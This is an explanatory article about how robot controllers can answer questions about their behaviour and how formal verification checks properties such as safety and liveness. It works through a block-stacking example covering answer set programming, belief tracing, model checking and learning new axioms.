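# Explaining robot behaviour on demand and verifying that autonomous agents meet desired properties

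## What does it mean to explain and to check a robot's behaviour?

An autonomous robot decides what to do next within the tasks that people give it. People who work beside the robot, or who must approve it for use, want answers to their questions about its behaviour and reasons to believe that it will follow certain rules. Research on explainable robotics develops methods for answering those questions. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, develops methods for showing that a system obeys rules stated in logic. Both concern the robot's controller, which turns observations and goals into actions.

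A robot arm has to put a yellow ball on an orange block, but a blue block is sitting on the orange one. The arm plans to move the blue block to the table first, and someone asks, "why do you want to pick up the blue block first?" Sridharan (2023) uses this example in *Integrated Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning for Explainable Agency in Robotics* to introduce a robot that answers such questions. A good, short answer is that the ball has to go on the orange block and the blue block is in the way. The same person may also want to know whether the arm will ever lift a block that is holding up another one, in this task or any other, and an answer about the blue block can't settle that.

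### Controllers that reason and controllers that learn

A knowledge-based controller chooses actions by reasoning with explicit statements about the world. Some describe the present scene, such as "the orange block is below the blue block". Others are axioms, which are general rules about what actions require and what they change. Two axioms from Sridharan's chapter are that the robot cannot pick up an object that is below another, and that it cannot pick up anything while holding something.

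A data-driven controller, which roboticists often call a policy, learns its behaviour from examples or rewards and is usually a neural network. It can turn camera images into arm movements, and nothing inside it has to correspond to concepts such as "below" or "blue". Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, similarly distinguish deliberative agents, which plan with a symbolic model of the world, from reactive agents, which respond to a stimulus without one.

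Designers tend to mix the two because each is weak where the other is strong. Nobody can write down rules that turn pixels into "blue block on orange block", and the physics of a gripper touching an object is often too messy for any usable equation. Jansen, Kochenderfer and colleagues single out this second difficulty in *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy*, their report on a 2024 seminar. Learning copes better with both. But Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that learned policies are hard to interpret, generalise poorly to situations unlike their training and can fail on inputs that an adversary has tampered with. In Sridharan's robot, logical reasoning produces a plan of abstract steps such as "pick up the blue block", and a probabilistic layer turns each step into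 finer movements and allows for uncertain perception. Neural networks help to judge whether a stack is stable when logical reasoning cannot. Other robots rely much more on learning. Recent household demonstrations often use vision–language–action models, which map images and a spoken or typed instruction to movements.

### The questions a robot may face

Sridharan's robot handles five kinds of question. The examples below are his, adapted in places to the block scene.

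| Question | Example | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the plan | "Please describe the plan." | The actions in order |
| Why action X? | "Why did you pick up the blue block?" | A later action that X made possible |
| Why not action X? | "Why did you not put the blue block on the tennis ball?" | A condition that rules X out: the tennis ball has an irregular surface |
| Why belief Y? | "Why did you believe that the orange block was below the blue block?" | An observation, or a rule and the facts that support it |
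| What would happen if? | "What would happen if the ball is rolled?" | A predicted outcome: the stack would become unstable |

Sridharan credits plan description and the two questions about actions, "why X" and "why not X", to Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*. Both questions are on their list, but plan description is not. They distinguish helping a person understand a plan from explaining why the planner made its decisions. The other questions on their list are why the robot's choice is better than the user's, why something cannot be done, and why the robot does or does not need a new plan partway through.

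Someone who asks for an explanation believes that the system knows something they don't. An answer such as "because it got me closer to the goal" is inadequate because it doesn't supply that knowledge. The question "why did you do A?" also often implies "I would have done B". When this alternative is stated or implied, the question is called contrastive, and B is its foil.

Answering such a question can take work. In an example from Fox and colleagues, two rovers share some survey tasks, and the user asks why Rover1 did not take a rock sample that the planner had assigned to Rover0. The researchers removed Rover0's option and ran the planner again. The new plan took about 63 time units, compared with 53 for the original, so one answer is that the alternative is slower. That answer works only if the user cares about time; by another measure, such as cost, the new plan might be better. Fox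 and colleagues were not quite satisfied with this answer and looked further. They found that Rover0 could not reach the soil site and did not carry the right camera, so the rock sample was the only useful job it could do. A person would want this reason, which the comparison of plan lengths, though correct, did not give.

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, approach the matter from the robot's side and ask what it must be able to do. They use "explainable agency" for four abilities:

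- explaining the decisions made during planning, including the alternatives considered;
- reporting the actions it carried out, in more or less detail as the listener needs;
- explaining how events departed from the plan and how it adapted, including what it would have done in other circumstances;
- putting all of this in terms people already use, such as beliefs and goals.

A robot can explain a decision when asked only if it has stored the options it considered and its reasons for choosing among them.

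Standards bodies have taken up some of these demands. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe a draft standard on transparency that grades what a robot offers its users. Level 3 requires a "why did you just do that?" function and level 4 a "what would you do if … ?" function. They judged both to be beyond the state of the art in robotics at the time. The level 4 question is about the robot's own conduct, for instance if its user fell down, whereas the rolling-ball question in the last row of the table is about what happens to the blocks.

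For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions from them. Only 9.8% were why-questions, while 21.4% were about details of what the robot had done. Participants also rated how important it was to them that a robot could answer. Questions about potential issues, such as what the robot would do if something went wrong and how it makes sure that it acts correctly, rated highest, at 4.01 out of 5. Why-questions rated second lowest, at 3.58. The study used only videos and texts, and people who live with a robot for months may ask other things. A system built to justify single actions is poorly suited to answering "how do you make sure you never do that?", because the answer has to cover every occasion.

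### States, runs and properties

To treat such a question precisely, engineers first need a model of what the robot can do. The standard one is a transition system, which Manganaris and colleagues define as a tuple (S, A, →, I, AP, L). For the block scene the parts are:

- S, the states: each possible arrangement of the objects, together with what the gripper holds;
- A, the actions: picking an object up and putting it down somewhere;
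- →, the transitions: triples (s, a, s′), each meaning that action a can lead from state s to state s′;
- I, the initial states: here just one, with the blue block on the orange block, the ball on the table and the gripper empty;
- AP, the atomic propositions: simple yes-or-no facts such as "the ball is on the orange block";
- L, the labelling: a function that gives, for each state, the set of atomic propositions true in it.

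The axioms restrict which transitions are possible. The arm cannot pick up an object that lies below another, so → contains no triple in which the arm lifts the orange block from under the blue one. A run, or trace, starts in an initial state and follows transitions, possibly forever.

A property is a precise statement about runs, usually written in temporal logic. The formula □p means that p is true now and at every later moment, while ◇p means that p is true now or at some later moment. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) writes this as □¬bad, where ¬ means "not". A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, written ◇good. The combined formula □◇p means that p comes true again and again without end, which can express the requirement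 that a robot keep visiting an office.

For the arm, one property of each kind is enough to start with:

- Safety: □¬(holding(x) ∧ on(y, x)), for any objects x and y. The gripper never holds an object with another resting on it.
- Liveness: ◇on(ball, orange). At some point the ball is on the orange block.

The arm's plan gives a run of four steps.

| Step | Action | State afterwards | Holding a support? | Ball on orange? |
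|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | Blue on orange, ball on table, gripper empty | No | No |
| 1 | Pick up blue | Gripper holds blue, nothing on blue | No | No |
| 2 | Put blue on table | All three objects on table, gripper empty | No | No |
| 3 | Pick up ball | Gripper holds ball, nothing on ball | No | No |
| 4 | Put ball on orange | Ball on orange, blue on table, gripper empty | No | Yes |

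The liveness property, ◇on(ball, orange), requires only one "yes" in the last column. There is one at step 4, so the property is true of this run whatever the arm does afterwards. The safety property requires "no" in every row, including any added later. It holds if the arm stops for good after step 4. If the arm instead lifts the orange block with the ball on top, the property fails at step 5 and remains false for this run.

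Failures of liveness are harder to catch. An arm that picks up the blue block, puts it back and repeats this forever obeys the safety rule but never finishes the job. An observer who sees only the run so far cannot conclude at any step that the ball will never reach the orange block.

### All runs, some runs, the present run

Verification means showing that a model or program satisfies a property in every run it allows. A finite model can have infinitely many runs, but it has only finitely many states. If each block can carry one object, nothing can rest on the ball and exact positions on the table do not matter, the block scene has fourteen states, seven with the gripper empty and seven with it holding something. A program can visit them all and confirm that the gripper never holds an object with another on top of it. Without the axiom about objects below others, the search quickly finds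 a counterexample, which is a run that breaks the property. In that run, the arm's first action is to lift the orange block with the blue one still on it.

The liveness property fails even with the axiom, because the model covers only what the arm can do, and the arm can shuffle the blue block for ever. The property holds in every run once the model also includes the controller, which follows its four-step plan, and the assumption that every grasp succeeds.

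Automatic search of this kind is called model checking. Dennis and colleagues distinguish checking a model of the system from checking the program itself, where the tool explores every execution of the actual code. Checking the code avoids any mismatch between model and program, but it is usually much slower. In both cases the result depends on the assumptions. Bollig (2026) warns in *Runtime Verification* that a verdict reached before the system runs may mislead if the model includes runs that never occur in reality. A model can also leave out things that do occur, such as a slipping grip. And a proof cannot show that the engineers chose the right property. An arm could satisfy both formulas above while setting the blue block down on somebody's hand. Winfield and colleagues describe verification as the question "is this system right?" and validation as the question "is this the right system?"

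Testing examines only some of a system's possible runs. For example, an engineer might set up thirty arrangements of blocks and watch what the arm does with each. Falsification is a more targeted form of testing, in which a program searches for an input that makes the system violate the property. A failure found this way is evidence that the property doesn't always hold, but finding none guarantees nothing about the untried runs.

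Monitoring checks the current run as it happens. A runtime monitor has access only to the steps so far, so Bollig gives it three possible verdicts: true, false, and "?" when those steps don't settle the matter. On the four-step run, a monitor with no information about the controller outputs "?" for both properties until step 4, when it outputs true for liveness and still "?" for safety. If it also has a model showing that the arm stops after step 4, it can output true for safety as well. Observed steps alone can never show that an unbounded ◇ property is false, so *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) restricts run-time checking of liveness to bounded versions, such as "the ball is on the orange block within ten steps".

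### Reasons that serve both purposes

Much of the research that pursues explanation and verification together uses BDI agents, which are programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. An agent's beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is now pursuing, with the plans it has adopted for them. Programmers usually supply a library of plans, each with the conditions under which it applies. For example, a robot arm might have a plan for moving an object to the table, which applies when the arm has the goal of putting something on a block and believes that the object is on that block. The agent adopts a plan when its goals and beliefs match the plan's conditions, so a log of those matches provides most of the answer to a question like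 "why did you pick up the blue block?"

An explanation tells a particular person something they do not know about one decision. A proof covers every run that a model allows, and it can be thousands of steps long without this being a problem. Neither can replace the other, because a robot can truthfully explain why it has just done something dangerous, and a controller proved never to do anything dangerous may be unable to explain why it turned left.

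Yet explaining and checking draw on the same material. The axiom about objects below others explains why the arm could not lift the orange block first, and it also removes the transition that would break the safety property. Dennis and colleagues argue for agents with explicit reasons for the sake of both explanation and checking. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) do the same in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*. Their design, which they had not yet built, puts a BDI agent in charge of a robot's main decisions and confines neural networks to narrower jobs such as vision. In their example, an inspector at a nuclear waste store asks a rover "why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The agent tries out the instruction internally, without moving the rover, and reports that the waypoint is too close to a storage drum. This exchange gives the inspector both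 an explanation and a small safety test, though the test covers only one instruction in one situation.

Explaining and checking both require more groundwork when the robot uses a learned policy. A language model can always produce a fluent answer to a why-question, but Wachowiak and colleagues warn that it may make the answer up without the robot's logs. Before the formula on(y, x) can be checked for a network that maps pixels to motor commands, somebody has to specify which images count as one block resting on another.

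## How can a robot answer questions from explicit knowledge?

Sridharan's block-stacking robot answers questions using the same rules and facts it plans with. When someone asks why it picked up the blue block, a program finds the relevant rules, checks which facts made them apply at that moment, and fills a sentence template with those facts. Sridharan developed the design over several years with Mota, Meadows and others, and describes it as a logician, a statistician and an explorer working together. The logician is the logical planner, the statistician is the probabilistic layer that carries out each step, and the explorer revises the robot's knowledge when something unexpected happens. The answers come mainly from the logical planner's knowledge.

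### Three kinds of axiom

The designer writes this knowledge in an action language, a formal language for describing how actions change the world. The language distinguishes fluents, which are properties that actions can change, such as a block's position, from statics, which are properties they cannot change, such as a tennis ball's surface. The designer mainly uses three kinds of axiom. The examples are from *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020), with the notation shortened.

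| Kind of axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Causal law | putdown(robot, A, B) causes on(A, B) | If the robot puts A down on B, then A is on B afterwards |
| State constraint | above(A, B) if below(B, A) | Whenever B is below A, A is above B |
| Executability condition | impossible pickup(robot, A) if below(A, B) | The robot cannot pick up A while A is below some object B |

Software translates each axiom into a rule of answer set programming, or ASP. A rule has the form head ← body, and means that the head must hold whenever the body does. The translation also adds time steps. With I standing for a step, the causal law and the executability condition become:

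- holds(on(A, B), I+1) ← occurs(putdown(robot, A, B), I)
- ¬occurs(pickup(robot, A), I) ← holds(below(A, B), I)

The other capital letters are variables for objects. Grounding a rule means replacing its variables with named things, for instance A with the orange block and B with the blue one.

*REBA* (Sridharan, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) sets out the main rules that are the same for every task. Under the inertia rule, a fluent keeps its value from one step to the next unless something changes it, so nobody has to write an axiom saying that lifting the blue block leaves the ball where it was. Under a closed-world rule, an action has not occurred unless the program establishes that it has. A "reality check" rejects any solution in which a predicted value contradicts an observed one. To get a plan, the robot adds its goal to the program and runs a solver, which lists the actions of a shortest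 plan as statements like occurs(pickup(robot, blue), 0). The plan is provably correct, but only if the world behaves as the axioms describe.

### Answer sets, defaults and two kinds of "not"

A solution of an ASP program is an answer set, and its contents are the robot's beliefs. Roughly, an answer set contains what the rules force the robot to believe and nothing else. The exact definition has to deal with conditions of the form "not a", because whether they hold depends on the very set that the solver is looking for. Fandinno and Schulz (2018), in *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming*, give the standard definition, which tests a candidate set M in two steps:

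1. Delete every rule that has a condition "not a" where a is in M.
2. Delete the "not" conditions from the rules that remain.

M is an answer set if it satisfies the remaining rules and no smaller part of it does.

A rule of thumb about stacking shows the test at work. Mota and Sridharan (2021), in *Answer me this*, give their robot the default that large objects on small ones are unstable. In short notation it is:

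¬stable(A) ← above(A, B), large(A), small(B), not stable(A)

Suppose a large red block sits on a small blue one. Let M be the three facts (red is above blue, red is large, blue is small) together with ¬stable(red). Since stable(red) is not in M, step 1 deletes nothing, and step 2 removes the rule's last condition. The facts and the trimmed rule then yield exactly M, so M is an answer set. If someone then tells the robot that the blocks are glued together, this adds the fact stable(red). Every candidate must now contain stable(red), so step 1 deletes the rule for the red block, and the robot no longer concludes that this block is unstable. The new fact has made it withdraw a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. Logicians call this non-monotonic reasoning.

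The rule contains two kinds of negation. "¬a" means that the robot believes a to be false. "not a" means only that the robot does not believe a to be true, so a may be false or unknown. For example, an axiom that forbids the robot to put a block down when ¬in_hand(block) applies only when the robot believes it is not holding the block. If the axiom uses "not in_hand(block)" instead, it also applies when a faulty gripper sensor leaves the robot unable to tell.

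Defaults can also have an order of priority. In an example from Sridharan and colleagues, a textbook is usually in the main library. If not there, it is usually in the auxiliary library, and if not there either, in the office. The robot's belief about where a particular textbook is then depends on what it has seen.

| What the robot has observed | Where it believes the book is |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Main library |
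| At step 0, the book is not in the main library | Auxiliary library |
| At step 0, the book is in neither library | Office |
| At step 1, the book is not in the main library | Auxiliary library, since step 0 |

The last row requires reasoning backwards. By default the book starts in the main library, by inertia it is still there at step 1, and the reality check then produces a contradiction. The program includes a consistency-restoring rule for each default, which allows the robot to set that default aside, but only when the program would otherwise have no answer set. The robot therefore concludes that the book was never in the main library, which in effect explains the surprising observation. This explanation is a best guess, since somebody may have moved the book in the meantime, and the robot can consider that possibility only if its axioms allow for it.

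### Tracing a belief to its sources

To explain a belief, the robot works backwards through the rules. Mota and Sridharan adapted the method, which they call belief tracing, from proof trees in classical logic:

1. Find the axioms whose head matches the belief in question.
2. Ground the body of each one and check whether the answer set supports the resulting statements.
3. For each axiom that passes, add a branch to a tree that has the belief at its root, and store the axiom and its supporting statements there.
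4. Treat each supporting statement as a new belief to explain, and repeat until no branch can grow any further.

Sridharan's example is the question "why do you believe object ob1 is unstable?" The trace goes like this.

| Belief to explain | Matching axiom | Support in the answer set |
|---|---|---|
| ob1 is unstable | An object with a small base is unstable | ob1 has a small base |
| ob1 has a small base | A big object has a small base if a small object is below it | ob2 is below ob1, ob2 is small, ob1 is big |
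| The three facts about ob1 and ob2 | None | These are the leaves of the tree |

The robot answers with the leaves: ob2 is below ob1, ob2 is small and ob1 is big. It omits the middle step about the base and the general rule that connects size with stability. Most adults can supply that rule themselves, but a listener who can't would have to ask again.

Tracing often ends at an observation. When asked why it believed that the red cube was below the blue cube at the start, the robot replies that it observed this at step 0. It cannot trace the belief further because the image processing that produced the observation is not expressed as axioms.

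A belief can have several supporting branches. The 2021 version of the architecture picks one at random, so the same question may get different answers. The 2023 version picks one of the shortest, which is more consistent but does not guarantee a relevant answer. For example, a block may be unstable both because its base is small and because the object under it has an irregular surface. If the branch about the surface is shorter, the robot will cite the surface even when the person was wondering about size.

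The four steps also need a safeguard against circular rules, which their description does not mention. If the program contains both "A is above B if B is below A" and the converse, a literal implementation would alternate between them forever. Answer sets themselves don't have this problem. They exclude two statements whose only support is each other, because the set without them also satisfies the rules.

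### From question to answer

The robot first has to work out what kind of question it has been asked. Existing software turns speech into text using a controlled vocabulary, labels the parts of speech and maps synonyms onto the robot's own terms. A component called the program analyzer then follows one of four procedures. Describing a plan takes less work than explaining an action, because the analyzer only has to list the actions in the answer set in order.

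To explain why the robot took action X at step I, the program analyzer finds the executability conditions that could have blocked any later action in the plan. It keeps each blocking fact that was true at step I but no longer true at step I+1. Each such fact is an obstacle that action X removed, and the answer pairs it with the later action it would have blocked.

Sridharan works through a plan of three actions.

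| Step | True before the action | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Orange is below blue, hand is empty | Pick up blue |
| 1 | Hand holds blue, nothing is on orange | Put blue on the table |
| 2 | Hand is empty, nothing is on orange | Pick up orange |

Suppose someone asks the robot, "Why did you pick up the blue block at step 0?" The robot later picks up the orange block, and it cannot pick up A while A is below B. Grounding this condition gives below(orange, blue), which is true at step 0 and false at step 1. So the robot answers that it had to pick up the orange block, which was below the blue one.

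That is a good answer, but the procedure can produce a worse one from the same plan. Putting the blue block down is also a later action. In *REBA*, the robot cannot put down something it is not holding. If the block-stacking robot has that axiom too, ¬in_hand(blue) also passes the test, because it is true at step 0 and false at step 1. The resulting answer would be "I had to put down the blue block, and I was not holding it", which is correct but unhelpful. In a later version of *Answer me this*, Mota and Sridharan have the robot choose the shortest answer and break ties at random, which does not favour the answer about the orange block.

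At step 1, the question "why did you put the blue block on the table?" leads to the condition that the robot cannot pick up one object while holding another. The robot had to pick up the orange block, and its hand was full. This explains why it put the blue block down, but not why it chose the table.

The procedure fails at step 2. No action follows the last one, so there are no conditions to look up and no facts to put into the template. The procedure therefore cannot answer "Why did you pick up the orange block?", although a person would find this the easiest of the three questions and say that picking up the block was the goal. The same problem occurs at the last step of the plan from the ball task, when the robot puts the ball on the orange block. One possible fix, which is not in the published algorithm, is to add an imaginary final action called "finish" that the robot cannot take unless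 the goal is true. The goal here is to hold the orange block, so the procedure would find ¬in_hand(orange) at step 2, find that it is no longer true at step 3, and pair it with finishing the task.

**Why not action X?** Here the program analyzer looks for executability conditions that rule out X itself and checks whether their bodies hold. Suppose someone asks why the robot, at step 1, did not choose the tennis ball as the place for the blue block. The matching rule is:

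¬occurs(putdown(robot, A, B), I) ← has_surface(B, irregular)

With the tennis ball as B, the answer set confirms the body, and the robot replies, "Because the tennis ball has an irregular surface."

The printed pseudocode seems to contain a mistake here. It repeats the "why X" procedure's requirement that the fact stop being true at the next step. A tennis ball always has an irregular surface, so the pseudocode, read literally, would return nothing for Sridharan's own example. The example works under his prose description, which omits this requirement.

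A more basic limit is that the procedure covers only actions the robot could not have taken. Mota and Sridharan (2020) report that their robot, asked why it did not pick up a toy pig, replied that the pig was not related to the goal. This answer is sensible, but if nothing prevented the robot from lifting the pig, no executability condition leads to the answer, and the published steps do not show where it comes from. Sometimes there is no reason to find. Sridharan notes that other plans would have been equally valid in one of his scenes, and the accurate answer to "why not?" is then that the robot could just as well have taken the other action. To tell a worse alternative from an equally good one, the robot has to make a plan that includes the alternative and compare it with the original plan, as Fox and colleagues did with their rovers.

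The fourth procedure, belief tracing, explains why the robot held a particular belief and lets a person ask follow-up questions. For example, if the robot has said that it could not pick up a block because another was on top, the person can ask why it believed that. The trace may lead back to an observation or to one of the robot's earlier actions.

The printed algorithm has no branch for questions like "what would happen if the ball is rolled?", which Sridharan's robot answers by mental simulation. The ASP program makes this fairly natural, since a statement like occurs(action, step) can describe a hypothetical action as well as a real one. A separate relation records what the robot actually did, which keeps hypothetical actions out of its history.

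### How much to say

A correct answer can still be too long, too vague, or about the wrong things. Sridharan and Meadows address this with a theory that places every explanation on three axes.

Abstraction is the level at which the robot represents the world. It might report that it fetched a cup from the kitchen, or that it moved to cell c2 of the kitchen and picked up the large cup by its handle. Specificity determines which considerations the answer includes. To justify putting the blue block on the table, a robot could mention only that it needed a free hand, or add that the tennis ball was too irregular and the other blocks too small. Verbosity is how fully the robot reports what it has selected. Its answer can range from only the last action of a plan and how that action achieved the goal to every action with its preconditions and effects.

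The robot chooses a level on each axis from cues in the request, such as "briefly" or "in more detail", and otherwise keeps its earlier setting. In the reported implementation, specificity and verbosity rise and fall together when someone asks for more or less, but the theory separates them. This is useful because a supervisor may well want all the considerations in very few words, which is hard to request with a single control for both.

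### Two levels of detail that fit together

If the robot can describe one movement both by rooms and by cells, the two descriptions have to agree. *REBA* makes this precise with two transition diagrams. The coarse one contains rooms and whole objects, while the fine one also contains grid cells and, if needed, parts of objects, such as a cup's handle. Bridge axioms connect the two diagrams; for example, anything in a cell is also in the room that contains the cell. If the robot grasps a cup by the handle in the kitchen and carries it to a cell in the office, the axioms let it infer that the cup is now in the office.

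The fine diagram is a weak refinement of the coarse one if it meets three conditions:

1. Every fine state, once its fine-level facts are removed, is a coarse state.
2. Every coarse state has at least one fine state that extends it, meaning that it contains the same facts and adds detail.
3. For every coarse transition from σ₁ to σ₂, and for any fine states that extend σ₁ and σ₂, a path of directly executable actions leads from the first fine state to the second. Every state along the path extends either σ₁ or σ₂.

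The last sentence of the third condition lets the robot explain a path by its coarse step. If that step is a move from the office to the kitchen, the path cannot pass through a third room, so "I moved from the office to the kitchen" is a fair summary.

Strong refinement, unlike weak refinement, considers what the robot can observe. It requires a path that brings the robot to a state matching σ₂ and leaves it with correct test results for whatever it can observe there. For example, a robot that looks for a book in the kitchen must be able to find out whether the book is there by checking cells. Sridharan and colleagues prove both kinds of refinement for their office example. They expect the same construction to work in many other domains, but the designer has to supply the cells or parts and the bridge axioms for each one.

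The proofs show that a suitable path exists, but a real robot may fail to follow it because wheels slip and cameras miss things. So the researchers allow each fine action several outcomes and estimate their probabilities from trials. For example, a robot tries ten times to move to a neighbouring cell. It arrives eight times, stays where it was once and ends up in a different cell once, which gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The statistician uses these probabilities in a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions when the robot is unsure of its situation and of what its actions will do. These models quickly become too large to solve, so for each abstract action the robot zooms in on the relevant part of the fine diagram. For a move between two rooms, this part includes the cells of those rooms but not the books in them.

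When the robot's probabilistic reasoning gives a result a high enough probability, for instance above 0.9, the robot records it as a plain fact in the history used for logical reasoning. This keeps the logical reasoning fast, and non-monotonic logic lets the robot recover if the fact turns out to be wrong. However, the robot's explanations don't show how confident it was. It says "I observed the red cube below the blue cube" whether it was 91% or 99.9% sure.

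### Asking back when a question is ambiguous

A question can be impossible to answer because it does not pick out one object or one moment. In one of the simulated scenes, "the yellow object" could be a duck, a cylinder or a block. Mota and Sridharan let the robot ask a question of its own, and choose it by three rules in a fixed order:

1. Prefer attributes that match as few of the candidate objects as possible.
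2. Prefer questions that mention few attributes, because long ones confuse people.
3. If several questions remain, prefer the attributes with the highest rank.

The rank is α × (human preference) + β × (detection complexity), where human preference measures how readily people use the attribute to describe things. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the illustrative figures for colour, 0.5 and 0.9, give a rank of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. Size comes to 0.5 and shape to 0.36. "Detection complexity" is an unfortunate name for a number that makes sense only as a measure of ease, since a higher value raises the rank and the aim, according to Sridharan, is to favour attributes that the robot detects easily.

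When told "please pick up the yellow object", the robot cannot use colour or size to distinguish the three candidates, which are all medium-sized, so it asks, "What is the shape of the yellow object?" It does not use the third rule.

Belief tracing can narrow down which object a person means before the robot asks anything. When told to put the green mug on the yellow object, the robot checks each yellow object for axioms that forbid the action. It rules out the duck, which has an irregular surface, and the cylinder, which has other things on top of it, then asks whether the person means the block. Asking remains important even when one candidate looks much more likely. In another exchange, the person asked the robot to move the yellow object onto the green cube. The yellow block was already there and the cylinder was still under other objects, so the robot suggested the duck, but the person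 wanted the cylinder.

Questions about the past can be ambiguous in the same way. After that plan, the person asked, "Why did you put the cube on the table?" The robot had moved two cubes to the table at different steps, so it asked for the colour, and from the answer it could identify both the cube and the step.

### Other ways to justify an answer set

Other researchers have built explanation tools for ASP programs in general. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) surveys them and updates Fandinno and Schulz's earlier survey. Many of the tools produce a graph that leads from a statement back to facts, much as belief tracing does, but the graphs differ in what they contain. Off-line justifications mark each statement as true or false, so they can also explain why something is absent from an answer set. Tools based on argumentation theory show which arguments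 support a statement and which attack it. Causal justifications distinguish joint causes from alternative ones.

The tool xclingo is the most similar in approach to the robot's sentence templates. *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz, 2020) describes how programmers write a short text next to a rule, in a comment that an ordinary solver ignores, and xclingo assembles these texts into a tree. Its second version uses support graphs, in which each true statement is labelled with one rule that supports it and has links from the statements that rule requires. A support graph counts as an explanation only if it has no cycles, a safeguard missing from the published steps of belief tracing. *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (2023) proves that every answer set has at least one such explanation.

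Support graphs leave out the "not" conditions, which matter for defaults. For the large red block on the small blue one, the graph would show the position and the two sizes, but not that the robot had found no reason to think the block stable. A person who knows about the glue would want to challenge that condition. Another tool, xASP2, includes such conditions in its graph and marks those that the solver had to assume. Belief tracing checks them but cannot explain them further, because no rule has a "not" statement as its head.

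Plans are hard to explain with any tool that works backwards through rules. ASP programmers usually have the solver generate candidate solutions and discard those that break a constraint. In a plan found this way, no rule forces the robot to pick up the blue block at step 0. The solver selected that action, and the plan containing it broke no constraint. Eiter and colleagues accept that when a statement rests on such a choice, there may be no better explanation than the choice itself. Sridharan's "why X" procedure avoids this difficulty by explaining an action in terms of what it made possible.

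However, an answer set doesn't show how the solver reached it. The robot can show that lifting the blue block made sense, but it cannot list the plans the solver tried and dropped, which the first ability on Langley and colleagues' list would require.

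## What if the robot has to learn part of its knowledge?

A designer who writes axioms by hand will leave some out. Suppose the block-stacking arm lacks the rule that it cannot pick up one object while holding another. It may then plan to lift the orange block while still holding the blue one. When someone asks why it put the blue block on the table, it should also be able to answer that its hand was full, but it needs the missing rule to find that reason.

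Sridharan's architecture lets the robot learn such rules. The robot first reasons with the axioms it has. It learns only when this reasoning fails, and how the reasoning fails determines what it tries to learn.

### Reasoning first, then a neural network

One of the robot's tasks is to look at a scene and judge which objects are partly hidden and which stacks are unstable. Sridharan and Mota (2022), in *Combining Commonsense Reasoning and Knowledge Acquisition to Guide Deep Learning in Robotics*, describe how the robot divides this task between reasoning and learning.

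The robot first turns the image into relations. It starts with rough, hand-written meanings for seven words about position, such as "above" and "behind", and three about distance, such as "touching". It then uses a few images and some human feedback to build histograms that give each word a more exact, measurable meaning.

The robot feeds the relations into the answer set program to work out whether each object is hidden or unstable. If this succeeds, the robot does nothing more with that image. If the program gives no answer, or a wrong one for a training image, the robot uses its axioms to pick out the regions of the image that matter for the task. A convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images, is then trained to map those regions to the correct labels. Later, the robot uses the network whenever the axioms give no answer.

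Sridharan and Mota report that this combination made more reliable decisions than neural networks alone and took less effort to train. They tested it on a small set of their own real and simulated images because they wanted to study learning from few examples, and the standard benchmarks are designed for learning from many.

The division of labour can fail after training. Training images come with correct labels, so the robot notices when its reasoning has gone wrong. In later use it has no labels to check against, so if a bad axiom produces a wrong answer, the robot accepts it and never passes the image to the network.

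The same image regions are also used to train a decision tree, whose branches can become new axioms. One such axiom is that an object is unstable if it sits on another object with an irregular surface. The robot can give this as a readable reason when someone asks about a stack. However, the network may have based the same prediction on other features of the image, so the axiom explains the stack's instability better than it explains the network's output.

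### From a failed pick-up to a rule

The robot learns rules about actions when the state after an action differs from the one it expected. If an expected effect is absent, something may have prevented the action, so the robot looks for a missing executability condition. If an unexpected effect appears, it looks for a missing causal law.

The arm does not know that it can't pick up a block while holding another. It is holding the blue block and tries to pick up the orange one. Its axioms predict in_hand(orange), but the camera shows the orange block still on the table. Because an expected effect is absent, the arm looks for an executability condition.

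One failure could have many causes. The orange block might be too large, or the gripper might have slipped. The robot therefore simulates the action from many starting states. Each time, it records the facts about the relevant objects and whether the outcome matched the prediction. It also replaces names with variables, so that "holding the blue block" becomes "holding some object B". The simulation has to use a model that captures the missing rule, such as a physics engine, because the robot's own axioms would predict success every time.

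A decision tree then looks for the question that best separates successes from failures. It measures how mixed a group of outcomes is by its entropy. If a fraction p of the attempts failed, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when all the outcomes are the same and 1 when exactly half are failures. Suppose the robot has made 100 attempts, 50 of them with something already in its gripper. All 50 of those failed, and 5 of the others failed because of slips. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is standard.

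| Question | Failures if yes | Failures if no | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all attempts together) | 55 of 100 | – | 0.99 |
| Is the gripper already holding something? | 50 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.23 |
| Is the target object large? | 28 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 0.99 |

The tree splits on the gripper because that question removes most of the entropy, while the question about size removes almost none.

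A branch has to pass several tests before it becomes an axiom. In the tabletop experiments, at least 95% of the examples at the end of the branch had to have the same outcome, and the branch had to have the support of at least 5% of the labelled examples. The "yes" branch here scores 100% and 50%. The candidate then needed at least 5% support in a separate set of examples, and it had to turn up repeatedly when the robot reran the procedure on different subsets of the data. If it passes, the robot adds this rule:

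¬occurs(pickup(robot, A), I) ← holds(in_hand(robot, B), I)

The planner will now put the blue block down before it reaches for the orange one, and the robot can explain why.

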